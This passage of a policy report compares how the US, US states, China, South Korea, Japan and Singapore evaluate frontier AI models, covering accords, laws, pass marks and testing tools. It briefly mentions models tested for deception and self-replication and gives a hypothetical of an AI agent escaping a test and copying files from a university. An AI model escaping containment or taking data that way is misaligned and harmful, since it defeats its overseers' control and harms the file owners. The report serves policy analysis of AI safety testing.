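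There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they apply much less to the rules for who gets access, how long a review takes or what the developer receives at the end. Britain and the other members of the Network have also spent two years learning to compare their methods, which they cannot do with a method they have not seen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a different weakness, which is that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes involving federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and the agencies would still make the final decision. This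 would add time and cost to a 30-day review, but it would provide an outside check without revealing secrets.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also said they would work to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

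Google, Meta and xAI signed this accord but did not sign the Paris declaration six weeks later. The American text may have been easier to accept because it leaves auditing to each company and the auditor it chooses. It mentions no common tests or published results. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own controls without finding out whether its model can hack a bank.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The signatories announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, so it could become the basis of a law, but for now it is at stage one.

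### What California and New York require

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a plan for reducing them, with redactions if necessary. CSIS finds that American bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation.

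SB 53 requires a developer to explain in a document how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, and how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds. The developer must follow that document, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If NIST finished AI 800-2, developers in California might have to explain how they had addressed it, which would give a voluntary guide a little legal weight. But a company could still describe a different method and use that.

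Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires outside evaluation. California's legislators added a requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. Companies only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity.

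The Seoul promises on company frameworks and thresholds are therefore at stage five in both states, but neither state has chosen a test method.

Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge their laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would override them. Congress had not agreed on one by the autumn. If Congress overrode the state laws without putting similar duties in their place, most of the country's legal requirements for evaluating frontier AI would disappear.

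### Three models for a testing body

Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the plans. All three executives want outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms, but they disagree about who should have the final say.

| Proposal | Existing body it resembles | Who would be in charge | Power over a release |
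|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | Could block a model from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, which could become a condition of market access |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites | A US-led international forum | Could deny access to frontier models and markets |

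Amodei's plan would give the public the clearest protection, since an agency could stop a dangerous model without asking the industry. It would need an act of Congress and many more specialists than a centre with $10 million can employ. An agency modelled on the FAA would also not necessarily be independent of the industry. The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work, a practice investigators criticised after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

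The body Hassabis proposed could start soonest, because companies could pay for it and join before Congress acted. This is probably why Altman and Elon Musk publicly praised it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test models and use the results to develop standards. But developers would be paying for the body that examines their products, so the federal overseer would have to be strong enough to stop them from setting an easy test. Reviews might also stay voluntary for years.

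Altman's forum would address the risk of dangerous models from other countries, which the others largely leave aside. It would certify countries as well as companies. But the Trump administration refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 and rejects global governance of AI, so it would have to change its position to lead such a forum.

Critics of all three plans fear regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Large developers, unlike start-ups, already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process. OpenAI's head of global affairs says that national requirements should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This would spare small firms but would not stop large ones from influencing the tests.

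### The case for voluntary standards

The administration mainly argues that compulsory rules would slow American developers while China catches up. In the June order, Trump wrote that the country leads because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents cooperation with industry as a way to strengthen cyber defences as well.

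Voluntary testing can also be defended on practical grounds, because companies know their models best and testing methods change too fast for legislation. Voluntary agreements gave American evaluators access to unreleased models in 2024, two years before the European Commission could enforce its rules. A company may also be more open with a government scientist who can't fine it.

The voluntary approach has not always been fast, though. NIST's guide to one common kind of test was still a draft ten months after it appeared, and the guidance on misuse has been in draft for longer. Voluntary agreements have also produced little public evidence. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which the government runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Buyers can use that information to compare cars, but they cannot compare frontier models on the government's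 hacking test because it is secret.

The recent incidents have weakened the case further. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited them in questioning "so much faith in self-policing", and expected the consequences of such failures to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

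Some of the companies now agree that voluntary measures are not enough. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national requirements, including common tests and independent assessment. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants laboratories to develop shared standards themselves, starting with how they monitor their models. It supports the state laws in the hope that Congress will copy them, and it endorsed two California bills on the qualifications and independence of AI assessors and auditors. The administration can still argue that regulation might favour large companies or entrench poor tests, but OpenAI's request makes it harder to argue that the leading developers could not cope with compulsory testing.

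## China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore: four national routes

China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Paris statement in 2025, but they have taken different approaches to testing. China requires companies to test public chatbots for forbidden content and sets numerical pass marks. South Korea is the only one of the four with a law that places safety duties specifically on developers of the most powerful models, and when the law took effect the government said that no model yet met its criteria. Japan publishes guides and relies on companies to cooperate, while Singapore provides free testing software.

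### China: a pass mark for permitted speech

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most of the country's standards on AI security. Companies, universities and state institutes do much of the drafting, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The CAC also decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public, so a TC260 document can have practical force even if it is formally voluntary.

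China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the Bletchley summit. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file the results with the CAC. In February 2024 TC260 published TC260-003, a technical document that explains how to do the assessment. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and draws samples from it. It also checks its training data and tests whether the model refuses the right questions.

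| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

This is more specific than anything in the G7 code or the EU's code of practice, neither of which sets a pass mark. The last test, which requires the model to answer harmless questions about subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, is also sensible. TC260 included it because a company could pass the other tests with a model that refused every awkward question.

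The tests can't reliably distinguish between models close to the pass mark. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on a score of 90% is about 2 percentage points, and a model that answers acceptably only 89% of the time would still pass about one time in six. A larger weakness is that companies write their own questions, so two companies could both report 93% on tests of very different difficulty.

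Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot may say. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which range from inciting people to overthrow the state to promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, other people's rights, and accuracy in sensitive uses such as medical advice. None of them covers whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a network or copy itself to another computer. In the document's general provisions, TC260 told companies to pay attention to those dangers, but it set no test for them.

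TC260's method became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in November 2025. It is a recommended standard, whereas those with the prefix "GB" alone are mandatory. The mandatory standard for generative services is GB 45438, in force since September 2025, which sets out how companies must label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. They must include a label that users can see and a hidden one in the file. The G7 had singled out this kind of standard in action 10 of its code, but only encouraged companies to help develop it.

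There is good evidence that the CAC uses the filing system. By the end of 2024 it had accepted 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. China's tests for political and other forbidden content have therefore reached stage five on this report's scale. However, the rules predate the declarations and serve a goal that most other signatories do not share. They also apply only to services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing.

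### China: guidance on dangerous capabilities

TC260 deals with dangerous capabilities in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework lists risks and matches them with countermeasures for developers, service providers and users. Both versions include the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility of people losing control of AI.

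The revision gave loss of control more space and made its prevention one of the framework's principles. It also covered open models in more detail and proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. But TC260 did not specify test items, metrics or capability thresholds for severe risks, and the framework is voluntary.

The most relevant Chinese tests come from researchers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including cyber attacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that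 none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line on biology and chemistry.

The laboratory used a published method, which is stage four, and evaluators elsewhere can read how it did so. But the work doesn't bind anyone. A Chinese company needs the CAC's approval for its chatbot's answers about politics, but it can release the same model without showing a regulator what information the model can provide about pathogens.

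### A plan for the world, and a new organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan supports standards work through ISO, IEC and ITU. It also calls for a safety system to test and evaluate risks, and for countries to share information about threats. These aims are close to those of the Western declarations, and just as vague about who would write the tests.

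Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mainly from the global South. The counts may differ because the first includes China.

China has promoted the organisation to developing countries mainly as a way to share AI, which may matter more to them than tests of models they cannot build. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. The organisation could become a place to agree on test methods, but it does not appear to have published any, so it remains at stage one on evaluation.

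### What the United States and China have said to each other

China and the United States build nearly all frontier models. China is outside the network of national institutes, so talks between the two countries are their most direct route to a shared approach. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, their presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between the two governments.

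Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in September, alongside trade talks. *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said only that the two sides had exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. But on the morning of his summit with Xi Jinping that week, Trump wrote of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is."

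After the summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, with another session due by November. *Urgent* (2026), a short notice from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, covers the same points as the White House fact sheet. Neither announcement included model testing or technical standards.

The White House did not define what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and copied files from a Chinese university. The United States might regard this as an ordinary security breach and China as an attack. If the American side then decided not to call, the channel would be of little use. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two weeks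 before the next session was due, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", a sentence quoted in full in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the clearest reference to evaluation in the talks, but it came from one government and described an expectation. Sharing practices would also fall well short of using the same test.

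Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention testing or standards. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

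The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Reuters report in AsiaOne: *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not mention this agreement. It is important if both sides keep to it, but it concerns who gives an order, and a government could follow it without evaluating any models. Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

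The talks have therefore not yet produced a joint text on evaluation, which would be stage one. One obstacle is that neither country would have much to offer from its official tests. The United States keeps its hacking benchmark secret from its own allies, and China's filing tests mostly measure forbidden speech. A realistic first exchange might cover a less sensitive topic, such as how to build a test environment that an agent cannot leave. This would benefit both countries and reveal little about what their best models can do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

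### South Korea: a law for the very largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers it with technical help from the Korea AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. The Act gives the institute a legal basis and lets the ministry support work on AI standards at home and in international bodies.

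Under Article 32, which covers advanced AI, the developer of a sufficiently large system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must send the results to the ministry. These duties resemble what companies promised in Seoul in 2024, but the Act doesn't oblige developers to set capability thresholds or hold back a dangerous model.

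A South Korean government decree sets the size threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) × the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the three institutes tested in their 2024 pilot, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and well below the Korean one.

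Under the decree, the system must also use the most advanced technology of its time and pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad met all the criteria. This is a little surprising, because Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The ministry may have relied on the other conditions, or it may have had no confirmed figures, which developers rarely publish.

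A high computing-power threshold spares small companies from paperwork, which was a large part of its appeal in Korea. It also targets the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger. A smaller model that specialises in biology might help a terrorist more than a huge general one, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

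South Korea's penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer that neglects its duties under Article 32 only if the developer ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not normally impose fines except in cases such as deaths or serious violations of rights. Fines outside these exceptions would therefore start in late January 2027 at the earliest.

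Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country, who submits their safety results. This requirement may prove more valuable than the fines, because if an American developer exceeded the threshold, a Korean official would have a named person to ask for the evidence.

There is some evidence of testing, though not of the largest models. In late 2025 the ministry released test results for Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and certification body, tested it with Korean-language questions about a range of harms, and it did better than comparable foreign open models. Such a test suits Korean users better than a translated American one, but it reveals little about severe risks because a model of that size was unlikely to pose them.

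The Act may also encourage testing through public purchasing. Government bodies that want to use AI in sensitive areas such as health care or hiring must give preference to products with a recognised verification or certificate. They can still choose other products, but the preference gives suppliers a commercial reason to get tested. South Korea has reached stage five for the duty to manage the risks of very large models. It relies on ministry guidelines for the method, and nobody outside government can yet see how well a developer has followed them.

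### Japan: detailed guides and a law without fines

Japan announced plans for an AI Safety Institute in the weeks after the Bletchley summit and created it in February 2024. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. It works with about a dozen ministries and agencies and does not regulate companies.

In September 2024 the institute published two guides and has since revised them. The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* is for people who develop or provide AI systems, especially those based on large language models. It covers ten subjects:

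- harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, and high-risk or unintended use;
- privacy, security and robustness;
- explainability, data quality, and whether others can verify how the system works.

For each subject, the guide explains what an evaluator should aim for and gives examples of things to check. To test for harmful output, for instance, an evaluator would try to get the system to provide information useful for crime or terrorism. The guide sets no pass mark and leaves the choice of metrics largely to the evaluator. None of the ten subjects is specifically about whether a model could escape human control.

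The companion guide covers red-teaming from the first plan to the final report. The red team first works out how the system is built and what an attacker would want from it, then chooses its attacks. This order matters because a bank's chatbot connected to customer accounts has weaknesses that the underlying model doesn't. In 2025 the institute also released open-source software for running evaluations, which companies can use to apply the guides.

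Japan's AI law, in full force since September 2025, adds little pressure to use them. Its formal name is the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, and promotion is its main purpose. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI policies. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice or guidance. The law has no fines, no duty to test a model before release and no computing threshold.

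In January 2026, for example, when users of xAI's Grok were producing sexualised images of real people without their consent, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X, the platform that hosts Grok, to improve its safeguards. The office could make the request quickly and publicly, which can put some pressure on a company that cares about its reputation in Japan, but it could not fine X under the AI law for refusing.

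Supporters of this approach point out that Japan already has laws on privacy, copyright, product safety and defamation, and that it was worried about falling behind in AI. A small institute can also revise a guide in months, while parliament would need much longer to correct a bad test written into law. But Japan learns little about who follows the guides, and the companies most likely to use them already take testing seriously.

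The guides have reached stage three, and the institute's part in the Network's joint exercises is stage four. The closest thing to a contractual requirement is the set of guidelines that Japan's Digital Agency issued in May 2025 for ministries that buy generative AI. They include a checklist for suppliers and provide for a chief AI officer in each ministry. They cover ordinary government uses, so a chatbot supplier may have to answer questions about security while the developer of the underlying model never deals with the ministry.

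### Singapore: tools that anyone can download

Singapore has no general AI law. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, leads work on testing tools, and a centre at Nanyang Technological University serves as the national AI institute. IMDA introduced AI Verify in May 2022, well before the declarations in this report, and in 2023 handed its development to a foundation with company members.

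AI Verify combines software tests with a questionnaire on 11 principles. The original software tests three of them (fairness, robustness and explainability) on relatively simple systems, such as a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. For the other principles, a company describes its procedures and provides documents as evidence. A developer can run AI Verify on its own computers and produce a report without showing IMDA the model. The AI Verify Foundation says that a report does not guarantee that a system is safe.

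IMDA launched Moonshot in 2024 to test large language models. An evaluator connects a model and picks a "recipe", which combines a set of questions, a prompt template and a metric. Several recipes make a "cookbook" on a subject such as safety in a particular language. Moonshot runs the questions, calculates the scores and can convert them to grades from A to E. Its red-teaming tools let a person try the same attack on several models at once.

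The grades are convenient for a manager, but they hide a judgement about how many failures to tolerate. If 80% is the lowest score for a B, an evaluator has decided that a system can fail one test in five and still get a B. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that recommends restaurants but alarming for one that gives medical advice. Users can change the grading scale, so a grade is hard to interpret without the scale and the score.

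In May 2025 IMDA asked for comments on a draft starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The draft covered four common problems: invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and prompts written to trick the system. It advised companies to test the finished application and, where necessary, its parts.

An invented example shows why the parts matter. A bank asks its chatbot 500 questions about its own products and finds 40 wrong answers. In 30 of those cases, the search software had given the model an outdated document, which the model summarised accurately. A better model would not have prevented those 30 errors, so the bank needs to fix its search. The model's score on a public benchmark would not have shown this.

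The advice came partly from a pilot in which IMDA and the foundation matched 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that used AI. The participants found that they usually had to create their own test data and that AI graders were useful only with careful human checks. The Network's institutes reached much the same conclusion about AI graders. The pilot, which tested real applications in fields such as health care and finance, is solid evidence of stage four.

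Singapore has also worked to align its tools with frameworks used abroad. In 2023 IMDA and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches the items in AI Verify with those in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide. A second crosswalk covers ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. A Singaporean company seeking American customers can use the first to look up which parts of the NIST framework its AI Verify evidence already supports.

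This saves work, but it mostly connects procedures. Even when two items on human oversight match, an auditor may not accept the same evidence for both, the difficulty the Infosys speaker described in Geneva. AI Verify also does not replace certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Neither the NIST framework nor the ISO standard includes a test of dangerous capabilities, so linking AI Verify to them does not add one.

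### What another country could use

The four countries' work differs in how easily others could take it up.

| Country | Firmest requirement | What others can obtain | Main limit for testing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Filing for public chatbots | Published content tests; research on dangerous capabilities | Official tests mostly measure forbidden speech |
| South Korea | Risk management above 10²⁶ operations | The text of the law; Korean-language test results | Safety reports go to the ministry |
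| Japan | Cooperation with government policy | Guides in English; open-source software | No duty to test or publish results |
| Singapore | None specific to advanced AI | Open-source tools and crosswalks | Mainly for applications and everyday harms |

Singapore's tools are the easiest to reuse. A ministry in Kenya could download Moonshot, add questions in Kiswahili and run them on the models its clinics use, without asking anyone's permission. It would still have to write good questions and check the AI grader's scores. Japan's guides would help it plan the test, and would also suit a country that lacks the staff to write guides of its own.

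Chinese filing results would be of little use to that ministry because a high score partly reflects how well a chatbot follows the Chinese government's line. But the ministry could easily adopt the idea of testing for excessive refusals as well as harmful answers. On severe risks, Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is probably the most useful from the four countries, because the lab published its methods and tested foreign models alongside Chinese ones.

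Of the four countries, only South Korea could eventually offer evidence that developers of the largest models are legally required to hand over. The Act does not require the ministry to publish that evidence, and developers will want to protect their secrets. But the Korean institute already belongs to the Network, so if a model meets the criteria, the ministry could let the institute share the test methods and a summary of the results with the other members, who must rely mostly on what companies volunteer.
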